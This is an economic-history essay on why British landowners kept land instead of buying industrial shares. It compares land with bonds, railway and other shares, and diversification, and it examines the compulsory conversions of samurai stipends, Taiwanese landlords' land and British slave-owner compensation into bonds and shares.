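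Stead suggests that landlords may also have accepted low rents in exchange for a steady income, with tenants bearing the risk of bad harvests and low prices. He compared pairs of estates owned by the same family, one where tenants never fell behind on rent and one where they sometimes did. In six of twelve comparisons, rents were significantly lower on the estate without arrears, by as much as 53%. Stead calls this mixed support, and the data come from only two aristocratic families. If he is right, though, land should be compared with bonds rather than shares.

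Stead explains that landlords wanted a steady income because they had large fixed commitments. Some of these came from keeping up appearances. A widow's jointure alone commonly took about 20% of an estate's gross income. In 1779 Lord Grosvenor had an income of almost £20,000, of which taxes, repairs and family payments took over 30%. He also owed interest on debts of £151,500 and was spending £7,000 a year on racing. A man with bills like these had good reason to avoid industrial shares, whose dividends might stop. Status could have kept him out of industry even if he had paid no premium for his land.

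### The income owners gave up

Land is easier to compare with paying off a mortgage than with shares, because paying off a mortgage earns a certain return equal to the interest saved. Suppose an owner pays 4% on a £60,000 mortgage, while his land yields 2.1% after costs and gains 1.25% a year from rising rents. He loses about 0.6% a year, or £370, if he keeps land he could sell to clear the debt. That is a modest price for staying a county magnate, and he would lose nothing at a mortgage rate of 3.4%.

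Keeping land for its status became more expensive when rents began to fall. Stead cites an estimate by Offer that mortgage debt still equalled 27% of the value of land in the United Kingdom between 1904 and 1914. Some of the borrowers may have been waiting to sell at a better price, so their debts don't prove that they kept land for its status.

Some owners knowingly accepted poor returns. Daunton reports F. M. L. Thompson's finding that the Duke of Northumberland's spending on improvements stopped paying after 1847, and that the Duke continued it more from a sense of responsibility than for profit. Thompson described well-run estates of this kind as subsidising farming "for social reasons". This is good evidence that money was not the Duke's only motive, though a sense of duty to tenants is not quite the same as a desire for status.

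Owners appear to have sacrificed the most income by keeping land in the 1920s, when Thompson estimated that land returned about 3% a year and securities 7 to 8%. An owner with £100,000 in land would have received £3,000 a year, which was £4,000 to £5,000 less than securities would have paid. His land would have had to gain 4 to 5% a year in value to make up the difference, but farm prices were falling after 1921.

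But securities that paid 7 or 8% were not as safe as the bonds that cautious sellers of land bought. At the roughly 4.5% that the Strodes' investments paid, an owner who kept land worth £100,000 gave up £1,500 a year. The calculation also assumes that he could have sold for £100,000. If he could have got only £60,000 in a poor market, the money would have earned £2,700 at 4.5%, less than the £3,000 he already had. Thompson's figures show that many owners could have had a higher income by taking more risk, but not how much of the difference they gave up for status.

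### Whether rich businessmen bought estates

If land brought rank, people with new fortunes and no rank should have been keen to buy it. Historians have debated whether they did since the 1980s, and *Open Elites* (1998) sets out the two sides. W. D. Rubinstein argued that the new rich of the nineteenth century mostly avoided large purchases of land, partly because the aristocracy had become more like a caste. Lawrence and Jeanne Stone studied the elite of three counties over 340 years and found few newcomers, most of them small gentry, office-holders and professional men rather than businessmen.

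Thompson replied that millionaire businessmen or their direct heirs had bought a good deal of land. In *The Landed Aristocracy and Business Elites in Victorian Britain*, he argues that any count of these purchases has to allow for the stage of life at which successful men bought estates. A manufacturer might keep his money in the firm until he was sixty and leave his son to buy the country house, so a count that stopped with the founder would miss the purchase.

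The choice of records can also determine the result. Probate values left out land before the 1890s, so a businessman with £1.2 million who spent £400,000 on an estate would have been recorded as leaving £800,000 and missed from a list of millionaires. A historian who selected the richest businessmen by probate value would therefore tend to select those who had not bought land. Rothery lists the use of probate records among the main criticisms of Rubinstein's work.

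Thompson also objected to the Stones' 2,000-acre minimum for an estate, because many wealthy newcomers had bought between 1,000 and 3,000 acres. John Bateman, who compiled the standard Victorian list of great landowners, had faced the same problem. He required both 3,000 acres and £3,000 a year from property. In his preface, on the local history site Preston History's *Bateman's Great Landowners* page, he explains why he excluded people who had the income but not the acres. In Lancashire alone he found 142 nearly landless people with that much income, and he presumed they were chiefly mill-owners. His list had 2,500 owners, and the tables in Preston History's *Bateman's Great Landowners appendices* show another 1,320 just below the line, so a slightly lower threshold would have enlarged the landed elite by about half.

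Land purchases look common under a broader definition. *Home wanted* (1999), a Times Higher Education review of a book by J. Mordaunt Crook, reports that up to eight in ten Victorian families worth at least half a million pounds acquired landed estates within two generations. Between 1858 and 1879, the count was 26 out of 30.

In *Businessmen and land ownership in the late nineteenth century*, Nicholas (1999) studied 295 businessmen from a biographical dictionary. He found that comparatively few were large landowners and that land made up a small part of their wealth. He concludes that if business and landed wealth did merge, it was not because businessmen became landowners.

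His finding can be reconciled with Crook's. Rothery's valuation of the Strodes' land works out at about £34 an acre. At that price, a man with £1 million could buy 2,000 acres for £68,000, or about 7% of his fortune. Nearly every millionaire could therefore have owned an estate while keeping more than 90% of his money elsewhere.

The Williams family of Hertfordshire lived much like this. The Reverend James Williams of Tring Park left about £500,000 in 1871, but Rothery lists the family's land rents at only £1,522 a year. At 35 times the annual rent, the land was worth about £53,000. His son Joseph built a house at Pendley, bred shire horses and often hunted six days a week. *The Times* remembered him as a traditional country gentleman. Rothery could not establish where the family's money came from, but the rents were too small to have produced it.

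Such purchases support the idea that land carried status, since the buyers had safer and simpler investments available. They also suggest that a buyer could get much of that status from a house and a thousand or two acres. Rubinstein and the Stones add that some businessmen got into county society without any estate, through public schools, marriage and invitations to hunt. An old family with 30,000 acres could presumably have sold most of them and kept its social position, so a wish for social rank doesn't explain well why it kept them all. Political influence is a better explanation, because a landlord with more tenants could sway more votes.

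### After land lost its political value

That influence shrank in the later nineteenth century. Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872, gave many farm labourers the vote in 1884 and created elected county councils in 1888. A review of David Cannadine's history in The New York Review of Books describes how aristocrats lost the power to nominate MPs and appoint magistrates. Rich men could also get a title more directly, because party leaders were giving peerages in return for contributions to party funds. (Land may already have lost an older use that the economist Douglas Allen gives it, as a pledge that its owner would serve the Crown honestly.)

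Land became cheaper relative to its rent, as it should have if buyers had been paying for influence. Rents fell by 27% between 1878 and 1910, while the price of farmland fell by almost two-thirds between the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

Lower expectations of rent growth could have had the same effect. Suppose that buyers always wanted a total return of 3.4% and never paid anything for status. Suppose also that in 1878 they expected rents to grow by 1.25% a year, and that by 1910 they expected them to shrink by 1% a year, as they had since 1878. The price would have dropped from 35 years' rent to about 17. With rents also down 27%, land would have lost 64% of its value. This matches the actual fall partly by luck, since the rent and price figures cover different land and different years. But the collapse in land prices is therefore not evidence that a status premium had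 disappeared, or that there had ever been one.

The timing of sales is only slightly more helpful. Owners who held land mainly for influence should have started selling in the 1880s. The wait until after 1910 fits the status explanation only if they could not find buyers sooner.

The status explanation fits better with who bought the land. Most buyers were tenants who wanted a secure farm rather than a place in county society. We would expect this if landowners had once outbid farmers because they valued the influence that came with land, and then stopped valuing it. But high wartime grain prices and rising death duties could also have moved land from landlords to farmers, so the change of ownership isn't conclusive either.

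The social attractions of land lasted longer than the political ones. Dale quotes the writer Rider Haggard, who complained that in counties where expenses used up the rent, land was becoming "a costly toy" for rich men, or a way to indulge a taste for sport. More than half a century later, in *Land Taxation*, the economist Colin Clark (1965) still counted shooting, fishing, contact with "the County" and the pleasure of looking over one's own property from the doorstep as part of the return on rural land.

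A family did not need many farms to enjoy these things. The Strodes kept Newnham Park as their main house until the 1950s, more than thirty years after they sold most of their land.

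## What new industries paid outside investors

In the early decades of the factory system, a landowner who wanted to move money into industry had very little to buy. Most cotton mills and engineering works belonged to one owner or a few partners, who expanded them by reinvesting profits. A partner usually worked in the firm or had relatives who did, and he was liable for all its debts. A landowner could lend to a mill at interest, but he could rarely buy a passive stake in its growth.

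For *Before the Cult of Equity* (2019), Campbell, Grossman and Turner collected monthly prices for about 5,800 securities traded in Britain between 1829 and 1929. The table shows how many companies in their sample had ordinary shares that outsiders could buy.

| | 1829 | 1849 | 1869 | 1899 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canals and docks | 75 | 37 | 27 | 19 | 9 |
| Railways | 3 | 87 | 112 | 169 | 94 |
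| Banks and insurance | 26 | 43 | 210 | 214 | 91 |
| Coal, iron, steel and metals | 0 | 0 | 21 | 83 | 82 |
| Spinning and weaving | 0 | 0 | 6 | 40 | 36 |
| General manufacturing | 0 | 0 | 23 | 47 | 53 |

The zeros make industry look more closed than it was. The figures up to 1868 come from a list of London shares, which would omit a spinning company whose shares traded only in Manchester in 1849. The figures from 1869 come from a magazine that also covered provincial exchanges. But even on that wider list, textile and general manufacturing companies were worth only £6 million out of £542 million in 1869. A rich outsider could have bought all of those shares and still owned very little of British industry. This is good evidence that closed ownership kept landowners out of factories, whatever they thought of trade.

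Many private firms sold shares later, once they were well established. The number of breweries in the sample rose from 7 in 1879 to 74 in 1899. By then the founding families had already benefited from the early growth, and they could choose when to sell. Brewery shares lost 1.2% a year over the next decade, though they later recovered strongly.

### Canals and railways

Canals and railways cost more than a few partners could raise, so their promoters sold shares widely. Early buyers of the best canal shares did very well. The Duke of Bridgewater's shares in the Trent and Mersey, for example, rose fifteenfold. But an investor who waited until the end of 1829, just before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, to buy canal and dock shares collected dividends of about 5% a year until 1868 and lost about half his capital.

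The table gives total returns, meaning dividends plus changes in price, as a yearly average.

| | Canals and docks | Railways | All British shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830s | 3.5% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| 1840s | 2.8% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 1850s | 4.2% | 10.4% | 8.2% |
| 1860s | 3.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

(The railway column seems to include foreign lines, among them French railways that soared in the 1850s.)

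In the 1840s British shares as a whole did worse than either canal or railway shares, probably because investors had far more money in railways when prices fell than when prices rose. Railways grew from 27% of the market's value in 1839 to 67% in 1849.

The index of railway shares peaked at 1,984 in August 1845 and fell to 673 by April 1850, a loss of 66%. To get Parliament's permission to build a line, a company had to name the people who had promised three-quarters of its capital, and Parliament printed their names. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner (2012) used the lists for 1845 and 1846 to see who these investors were.

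Gentlemen, nobles and members of the armed forces promised 34.3% of the money, slightly more than merchants. Women and clergymen, the supposed victims of the boom, promised 1.2%. Campbell and Turner describe the gentlemen as mainly men without an occupation who lived on rents, so rentiers as a group did not avoid the leading new industry. But the lists don't show how many of them owned landed estates or how soon they sold their shares.

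Knowledge of business helped investors choose railways. Merchants and manufacturers picked ones whose shares did better, both on the first day of trading and in the long run, and so did people who lived near the line. The upper classes picked worse than merchants but better than women and clergymen. But members of the committees that promoted new railways tended to back the less successful ones. Among shareholders in the Great Western, an established company, upper-class investors were relatively good at selling in time.

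Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that the way companies sold shares magnified both gains and losses. Suppose a gentleman pays a £2 deposit on a £20 share and owes the other £18 as the line is built. If investors come to expect the fully paid share to be worth £22, his part-paid share is worth £4 and he has doubled his money. If they expect it to be worth £18, his share is worth nothing and he still owes £18.

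A careful outsider might have foreseen the losses. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors had trustworthy figures showing that there would not be enough demand for all the new railways. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, finds that investors forecast dividends well in the short term but not further ahead. Both may be right, since an investor could know that promoters were planning too many lines without knowing which would suffer or when prices would fall.

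Even a badly timed purchase could pay off for someone who bought widely and did not borrow. British share prices fell 53% between 1845 and 1850. Assuming average returns for each decade, a buyer at the peak who reinvested his dividends would have recovered his money by about 1857. By about 1869 he would have overtaken an owner of government bonds, which returned 2.8% a year over the century. Farm rents were rising for much of that long wait, so a landowner who ignored railway shares in 1845 had not obviously made a mistake.

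### Shares and farmland after 1870

Between 1870 and 1913 British shares returned 5.1% a year, of which 4.6 percentage points came from dividends. Suppose one man put £100 into farmland in 1878 at 35 times its annual rent, another put £100 into a broad range of British shares, and both spent the income. If a quarter of the rent went on costs, and the agricultural depression cut rents by 27% and land prices by 64%, they would have done roughly as follows by 1910.

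| | Income received | Value in 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | £59 | £36 |
| British shares | £159 | £117 |

Investors in 1878 could not have counted on a gap this wide. If rents had kept growing at their earlier rate, land would have returned about 3.4% a year, 1.7 percentage points less than shares. That difference is close to the gap between land and industry in Prussia. The share returns may also be too high, because Campbell and colleagues do not measure what shareholders lost or gained when a company left the list.

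An investor could earn most of this return without much skill. Over the century from 1830, the 30 largest British companies returned 4.9% a year, compared with 5.3% for all British shares. From the late 1860s, investors could also buy shares in an investment trust, a company that owns the securities of many others. The trusts in the sample, which numbered 3 in 1869 and 47 in 1899, returned 6.6% a year between 1869 and 1929.

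Picking the newest industry would not have been a reliable way to choose investments. Over those sixty years, breweries returned 8.3% a year and insurance companies 8.0%, while oil companies returned 1.7%. Coal, iron and steel returned 7.0%.

A landowner also did not have to send his money abroad, as the Earl of Leicester did. Foreign shares returned 5.2% a year between 1870 and 1913, almost the same as British ones. An older method, which weights all companies equally, puts foreign shares ahead, at 9.0% against 6.8%. But a large investor could not have put as much money into the tiny companies as into the huge ones.

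Some shares were riskier for the rich. In 1869 insurance companies had on average collected only 16% of the face value of their shares, and they could demand the rest if they got into trouble. A landowner who had paid £10,000 for such shares when they were newly issued might have to find another £52,500. A shareholder with few other assets could not have paid, but one with an unsettled estate might have had to sell it.

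### Why holding five firms is not enough

Suppose an investor puts £1 into each of 100 new firms. Thirty years later, 50 of the firms have failed, 46 of the stakes are worth £1 each and four are worth £100 each, so the investor has £446.

Now suppose he picks only n firms at random. The chance that he misses all four winners is

((100 − n)(99 − n)(98 − n)(97 − n)) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97)

| Firms held | Chance of missing all four winners |
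|---|---|
| 5 | 81% |
| 16 | 49% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | none |

Investors who pick five firms out of 100 make the same average return as those who buy all 100, because a few of the pickers become very rich. But four in five pickers make no profit. A landowner who tried a handful of industrial investments, lost money and went back to land may have chosen no worse than anyone else.

Diversification works for outside investors only if the most successful firms sell them shares. If the four best firms are private partnerships, an outsider who invests in all the other 96 ends up with £46, less than half of what he put in.

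American shares show a similar pattern. Bessembinder (2018), in *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, found that most shares listed since 1926 earned less over their lifetimes than one-month government debt. The best 4% of companies accounted for the market's entire net gain over that debt. Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, extended the analysis to 29,754 shares through the end of 2025. The mean lifetime return was more than 30,000%, but the median was negative.

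Compounding causes much of this imbalance. A share that doubles ten times is worth 1,024 times its starting price, but no share can lose more than 100%. Morrow (2026), in *The last century was great for US stocks*, reports that 46 shares, about one in 650, produced nearly half of the century's gains. The market as a whole returned 10.1% a year.

The figure of 46 shares understates how common winners were, because a company that is already huge can add billions of dollars while earning an ordinary return. Company size does not affect the negative median in this way. The imbalance may have been milder among Victorian shares, since nearly all of their return came from dividends rather than rising prices.

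### Established companies and the computer

Someone who owns every listed share can still miss a new industry if its firms have not yet listed. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that this happened with computing. In their account, investors realised by early 1973 that computers would transform business and that established companies would resist the change. The shares of those companies fell at once. The firms that would gain were still private or did not yet exist, so the market recovered only when these firms began to list in the 1980s.

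The value of listed American companies fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed low for about a decade. By 1996 it had reached 132%. Companies already on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise between 1981 and 1996, according to *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000). The rest came from companies that joined later, such as Microsoft, which first sold shares to the public in 1986.

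Oil prices also jumped in 1973, but Jovanovic argues that oil was too small a part of most companies' costs to explain the fall in share prices, and that shares in industries that used a lot of it fell no more than others. The hardest-hit industries were the ones that relied most on information technology. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that higher fuel bills caused the fall, but expensive oil could also have hurt shares through inflation and recession. Hobijn and Jovanovic's explanation also requires investors to have foreseen a great deal in 1973, when Intel had only just developed its second microprocessor.

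The figure of less than a fifth also overstates what shareholders missed. When a private company lists, its whole value is added to the market's total, even though nobody made that much money that day. An old family firm that first listed in 1975 would also count as a newcomer. An investor who kept buying new companies as they listed would have shared in their later growth and missed only their gains while private, which is one form of displacement risk.

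Outside investors had a better chance in the age of electricity and the car. Companies that listed in the 1920s were worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998, almost as much as those that listed in the 1970s, even though many of their first shareholders went through the crash of 1929. In June 2000, Jovanovic expected the new internet companies that survived to repeat this success, and share prices fell sharply over the next two years.

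### Fortunes that could have bought anything

Most rich American families in the twentieth century fell behind, even though they had few of the difficulties a Victorian squire faced. They could buy and sell shares easily, and many of their fortunes already consisted of shares.

*The puzzle of the missing billionaires* (Powell, 2023) is an excerpt from a book by the investment managers Victor Haghani and James White. They calculate that a family with $5 million in 1900 could have put it in the American stock market, spent a reasonable amount and produced about 16 billionaire households by now. If a quarter of the 4,000 or so millionaires of 1900 had started with that much and done the same, their heirs would include nearly 16,000 billionaires. *Forbes* counted just over 700 American billionaires in 2022, and hardly any traced their money to a millionaire of 1900. The calculation overstates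 what families could have earned, because no family in 1900 could buy the whole market cheaply in a single fund. But even with a much lower return, thousands of the expected billionaire heirs would still be missing.

Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, followed the 297 families on the first *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans, published in 1982. Only 69 still had a member on the list in 2014. Arnott and colleagues estimate that the average fortune grew sixfold over those 32 years, before inflation. A portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds would have grown 28-fold.

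That portfolio's owner paid no tax and spent nothing, so the comparison is unfair. But someone who held shares of large American companies and spent every dividend would still have seen his capital grow 18-fold, so living off the income can't explain the whole gap. An estate tax that took half the fortune once would cut that growth to ninefold, and gifts to charity, extra spending or poor investments would have to account for the rest.

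Division among heirs also makes fortunes seem to vanish. Cornelius Vanderbilt, who made his money in ships and railways, left his eldest son $100 million in 1877. When 120 of his descendants met in 1973, none was a millionaire. If the $100 million had stayed the same, an equal split would have given each of them about $833,000. Suppose instead that a fortune grows by 3% a year after tax and spending, and that each heir has three children. After a century and four generations, the fortune is 19 times as large, but each of the 81 heirs has about a quarter of what the founder had.

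Haghani and White put more weight on how much families risked on a single investment. Haghani took part in an experiment that gave 61 people with financial training $25 each to bet on a coin that they knew would land heads 60% of the time. They could toss it about 300 times and win up to $250. More than a quarter of them lost everything, and only a fifth reached the maximum. The typical growth of a player's money per toss, if he always bets a fraction f of it on heads, is

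(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

At f = 0.2 this is about 1.02, so his money grows by about 2% a toss. At f = 0.5 it is about 0.97, so he loses about 3% a toss even though the odds are in his favour. A family that keeps its whole fortune in one excellent company takes the same kind of risk, as the Duke of Devonshire did with one promising town. Haghani had about 80% of his family's liquid wealth in his own hedge fund when it collapsed in 1998.

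Arnott and colleagues go too far when they call dynastic wealth "simply a myth". They calculate that the Rockefellers lost 97% of their wealth relative to the average American's income between 1918 and 2014, but the 2014 figure counts only David Rockefeller, the only one of hundreds of relatives still on the *Forbes* 400. Rich families have also become more likely to stay rich. *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400* (Fernholz and Hagler, 2024) compares families' ranks with their ranks five years later. The correlation rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010, and fewer new families entered the top 100. Part of the change may come from *Forbes* keeping better records.

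Zheng (2021) tracked the wealthiest American households from 1982 to 2018 and found that new entrants accounted for more than 80% of the long-run rise in that group's share of wealth. The fortunes of the newly rich also grew faster than those of older households. An heir who sold the family company and bought the whole stock market could have avoided ruin and still fallen behind founders whose firms he could not invest in until they went public.

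## When governments turned elite claims into bonds and shares

A British landowner who kept his farms may have lacked the legal power to sell, a buyer, or the wish to sell. When a government compulsorily replaces an old asset with bonds or shares, it removes the first two obstacles, because the recipient can sell the securities. If he still ends up with no stake in the new industries, the cause must be something else, such as a need for cash, poor judgement or a lack of industrial shares to buy.

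These conversions are flawed experiments. Governments often paid less than the old asset was worth, so the recipients became poorer just as they became free to invest. They also could not choose the timing, unlike the British owners who waited until 1910 to sell.

### Samurai stipends become bonds

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warriors, about 5% of the population. Around 1600 their lords, the daimyo, moved them off the land into towns, and by the nineteenth century most were salaried officials. A family's main asset was its stipend, which it could pass from father to son but not sell. After the revolution of 1868, the Meiji Restoration, the new central government abolished the lords' domains and took over the stipends. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (Yamada, 2021) puts the stipends' cost at more than 30% of government spending.

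In 1873 and 1874 the Japanese government offered to buy out samurai stipends, and about a third of those eligible accepted. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory and issued bonds worth ¥174 million, which brought the total, including the earlier conversions, to ¥210 million. Basco and Tang's *The Samurai Bond* puts that total at nearly half of national income.

The terms were hardest on the rich. Interest on the bonds gave the poorest samurai nearly as much as their old stipends, but those with stipends above ¥70,000 received only a quarter of theirs. The government's yearly bill fell from ¥34.6 million before 1868 to ¥12.8 million. Revolts broke out within months, and in 1877 more than 30,000 former samurai joined the largest of them.

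Holders could sell their bonds from 1878, but this was a bad time to sell because rapid inflation until 1881 reduced what the fixed interest payments could buy. Basco and Tang suggest that samurai who doubted the government's promises may have sold at a discount. Suppose a samurai sold a ¥100 bond paying 7% for ¥80. The buyer would earn 8.75% a year and gain another ¥20 when the government repaid the bond. The government redeemed all the 7% bonds, which made up 62% of the issue, by 1891 and the rest by 1906. Prices fell between 1881 and 1885, so a family that could afford to keep its bonds regained much of the purchasing power it had lost.

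### Who put bonds into banks

The government also gave the samurai a new way to invest their bonds. From 1876, the founders of a "national bank", which was privately owned despite its name, could supply 80% of its capital in government bonds and the rest in currency. The bank could issue its own notes against the bonds and lend out the notes, earning interest on both the bonds and the loans. Yamada explains that the government wanted to stop samurai from selling their bonds for gold and driving down bond prices.

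Only four national banks had opened in Japan under an earlier, stricter law, but by 1879 there were 153 (Shizume and Tsurumi 2016, *Modernizing the financial system in Japan during the 19th century*). Samurai and nobles had supplied 76% of the banks' capital, and merchants less than 15%.

The banks were small compared with the bond issue, so the old elite could dominate the new industry, as that figure suggests, with only a minority of its bonds. Only 27% of the bonds by value went into banks, and even this may overstate how much samurai invested, because banks also bought bonds for themselves. Basco and Tang's figure for samurai-owned bank capital in 1884, ¥30.7 million, equals about 18% of the 1876 issue.

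Fewer than one in ten of the former samurai who received bonds owned bank stock in 1878. Jha (2012), in *Swords into Bank Shares*, counts 310,971 samurai bond recipients but only 29,360 samurai and noble shareholders.

Much of the national banks' capital came from the former lords, who founded the Fifteenth National Bank in 1877. Shizume and Tsurumi's figures for the average capital of the national banks in 1881, with and without this bank, imply that it had about ¥18 million, or 41% of the total. The richest recipients of the 1876 bonds received those paying 5%, which made up 18% of the issue. If these people supplied all of the Fifteenth's capital and ordinary samurai supplied the rest of the ¥30.6 million that Jha reports for 1878, the richest recipients provided about 59% of the capital, far more than their share of the bonds.

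| | Bonds received | Put into national banks | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former lords and other rich recipients | ¥31 million | ¥18 million | 57% |
| All other samurai | ¥143 million | ¥13 million | 9% |

These rough estimates combine figures from different years, and both percentages are somewhat too high because part of each bank's capital was currency. But these errors are too small to explain the gap. The people who had lost the largest fraction of their income moved the most into banking, presumably because they still had plenty to live on. The government also helped by promoting the bank with their money in mind. Yamada credits the bank with financing railways and textile mills when merchants hesitated to invest in technology they did not understand.

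On Basco and Tang's figures, samurai owned 36% of all bank capital by 1884, but historians disagree about whether they led the creation of modern banks. In *The Role of the Samurai in the Development of Modern Banking*, Yamamura (1967) questioned the common view that they did. The Seventeenth National Bank shows how hard it is to judge who led a bank. Merchants put in slightly more of its first capital than samurai did, but a former domain's chief minister organised it and most of its officers were samurai. Yamamura classed it as mainly a samurai bank, while the historian Asakura thought merchants ran it. Yamamura also gave more weight to private banks and moneychangers, where commoners predominated.

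The samurai share of national bank stock fell too, from 75% in 1882 to 58.5% in 1884 (Basco and Tang 2021, *Banks, Credit Supply, and the Life Cycle of Firms*). The value of their stock was almost the same in 1884 as in 1878, at about ¥31 million, so their share fell over those years mainly because other people invested more. The stock may not have stayed with the same families, though, since poorer samurai could have sold shares to richer ones without changing the total.

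### Regions that received more bonds

Basco and Tang wanted to know whether places that received more bonds developed differently. The value of bonds per head ranged from ¥40.42 in Tokyo to ¥0.14 in Yamanashi, largely because of where samurai had lived under the old regime. They compared 38 prefectures, the main regional units of Japan, using an equation of this form:

growth = a + b₁(earlier income) + b₂(bonds) + b₃(stations) + b₄(bonds × stations) + other controls

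Here "bonds" is the value of bonds issued per head in 1876, and "stations" is the number of railway stations per head in 1885. The coefficient b₄ measures whether bonds had a larger effect in places with railways, where there was more to invest in.

The bonds had no detectable effect on total growth in any period up to 1940, but they did change its composition. In prefectures with both bonds and railways, services such as shops and finance grew faster, farming grew more slowly, and workers moved from farming to service jobs. The combined effect on farming faded from −0.083 for 1874–1890 to −0.018 for 1874–1940. Manufacturing grew faster up to 1909 in places that had both early railways and more bank capital held by samurai.

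The bonds were not essential for industry. Osaka received very few and still became the centre of cotton spinning, an industry that raised its starting capital by selling shares. Basco and Tang also have only one year of data from before the conversion, so they can't check whether the prefectures were already developing differently.

The study tracks places rather than people. If a samurai in Tokyo sold his bond to a merchant in the same city, his family would lose its stake in the new economy, but Tokyo's figures would not change. Bank shareholders could also lose money even where the local economy was lively. In their 2021 study, Basco and Tang found that firms failed sooner in prefectures with more bank capital, which they attribute to banks lending to riskier businesses.

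### What became of the samurai

According to Yamada, many samurai lost their bonds in speculation because they did not yet know how markets worked. Some started businesses, and Iwasaki Yataro, who founded Mitsubishi, became one of Japan's most successful industrialists. But Basco and Tang found no documented evidence that samurai commonly sold bonds to invest directly in firms.

The government lent them ¥5.3 million to start businesses. Yamada cites a survey of 342 state-backed ventures, of which 46% had good financial results, 19% bad and 35% mixed. Ventures run by men of higher rank generally did better, which the historian Yukio Okamoto attributes to their larger capital and administrative experience. Falling prices in the 1880s hurt all these businesses, though silk producers had a growing export market.

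Jobs supported former samurai more reliably than investments did. About 30% of them went to work for the new state, where they at first held nearly 80% of the posts, and many others became teachers. By one estimate, more than half of samurai households eventually had an income from state employment or business. Their children also did better at school than most. Like the sons of American planters after 1865, they could lose their wealth and still keep much of their social position.

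Jha argues that bank shares also had a political use, because they gave samurai a reason to want the new order to succeed. He estimates that in the English Parliament of the 1640s, owning shares in overseas companies made members who were not merchants about 25 percentage points more likely to side with Parliament against the king. As of 2012, the Japanese part of the project, with Kris Mitchener, had not produced a similar estimate. The samurai revolts ended soon after the banks opened, but the army had just crushed the largest one, and more than nine in ten bondholders owned no bank shares.

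### Taiwan's landlords become shareholders

In 1953 the Nationalist government, which had retreated to Taiwan from mainland China four years earlier, made Taiwan's landlords sell most of their rented land so that tenants could buy it. Each landlord could keep 3 hectares of average rice land. Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025) report in *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* that the proportion of farmland owned by the people who farmed it rose from 59% to about 90%.

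Taiwan Today gives the price as 2.5 times the yearly main crop. Since the legal rent was 37.5% of the crop, landlords received less than seven years' rent, whereas English land was valued at 35 years' rent in 1873. The government paid 70% of the price in bonds and 30% in shares of four state companies, which then became private. It repaid the bonds, with 4% annual interest, in 20 half-yearly instalments of crops or their cash value.

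Suppose a landlord gave up land that grew 100 tons of rice a year and had earned him 37.5 tons in rent before tax. In exchange, he received bonds worth 175 tons and shares worth 75 tons. The bonds paid an average of about 21 tons a year for ten years and then nothing. To match his old rent, the shares would have had to pay about 22% a year while the bonds lasted and 50% afterwards, unless he had saved and reinvested some of the bond payments.

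Taiwan Cement, the most successful of the four companies, came close to the first of these targets. By 1964 its dividends were near 25% a year and its shares sold for twice their face value, according to Taiwan Review's *Free Enterprise For Prosperity* (1964). The paper company nearly collapsed, which the magazine blames on a manager who turned out to be a Communist agent. The industrial and mining company went from 51 plants and mines to nine, partly because shareholders had split some off in the hope of higher profits. The agricultural company broke up into several businesses, all of them profitable by the magazine's account. The government published the magazine and had an interest in presenting the sale as a success.

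According to a widely repeated account, many small landlords sold their shares early and cheaply to a few rich families. Reliable figures for the number of sales or the size of the discount are hard to find. Anyone who did sell cement shares at half their face value gave up three-quarters of their 1964 price, as well as the dividends. Taiwan Review says that most of the company's shareholders were still former landlords. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how many of the original recipients no longer held shares or how much of the company the largest families owned.

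Landlords may also have done well out of the land they kept. Chiang and colleagues think that the government met little resistance because it had no ties to the island's landowners. Liao and Chu (2015) disagree. In *A Middle-of-the-Road Land Reform*, they describe landlords who lobbied hard, had an ally in the cabinet and won large concessions. For example, provincial officials greatly widened the exemption for rented farmland in urban areas at the landlords' request. A family with land on the edge of a growing town could therefore have profited from industrialization without owning industrial shares. Liao and Chu's account is the better guide to how much landlords resisted because they studied how the law was made, but it does not measure what the exemptions were later worth.

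### Compensation for British slave owners

When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it granted the owners £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, and gave the enslaved people nothing. The owners received cash or government stock, which those in Britain could use to buy railway and bank shares just as the first railway boom was starting.

The Legacies of British Slavery project at University College London has catalogued the claims. Roughly half of the money went to people living in Britain, who were a small minority of the claimants. Many plantations were mortgaged and creditors collected much of the money, so a large award did not always leave the owner with much to invest. The project has traced recipients and their families into railways, banks, insurance companies and country houses. These biographies show that some slave owners moved into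 new industries, but they do not show what proportion of the £20 million went into them.

The economists Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth used the compensation claims to map slave-owning wealth across Britain. They found that places with more of this wealth had more manufacturing and less farming by the 1830s. This is evidence that money from slavery helped British industry, but most of that money had arrived before abolition, so the finding offers little evidence about how owners spent their compensation.

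### Why the results differed

| | Samurai | Taiwanese landlords | British slave owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | ¥210 million, including earlier conversions | 2.5 years' main crop | £20 million |
| Form | mostly bonds, which holders could put into banks | bonds and shares in four named companies | cash or government stock |
| Protection from inflation | none | bonds linked to crops | none, but prices were fairly stable |

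Only the Taiwanese government gave the old elite industrial shares directly. Even landlords who were reluctant to buy shares therefore owned some, at least at first, but they could not choose the companies, and four companies were too few to provide much diversification. The samurai had more freedom, but shares in a local bank were the easiest thing to buy with their bonds. British slave owners had the widest choice of investments, but less is known about what they did with their compensation than about the other two groups.

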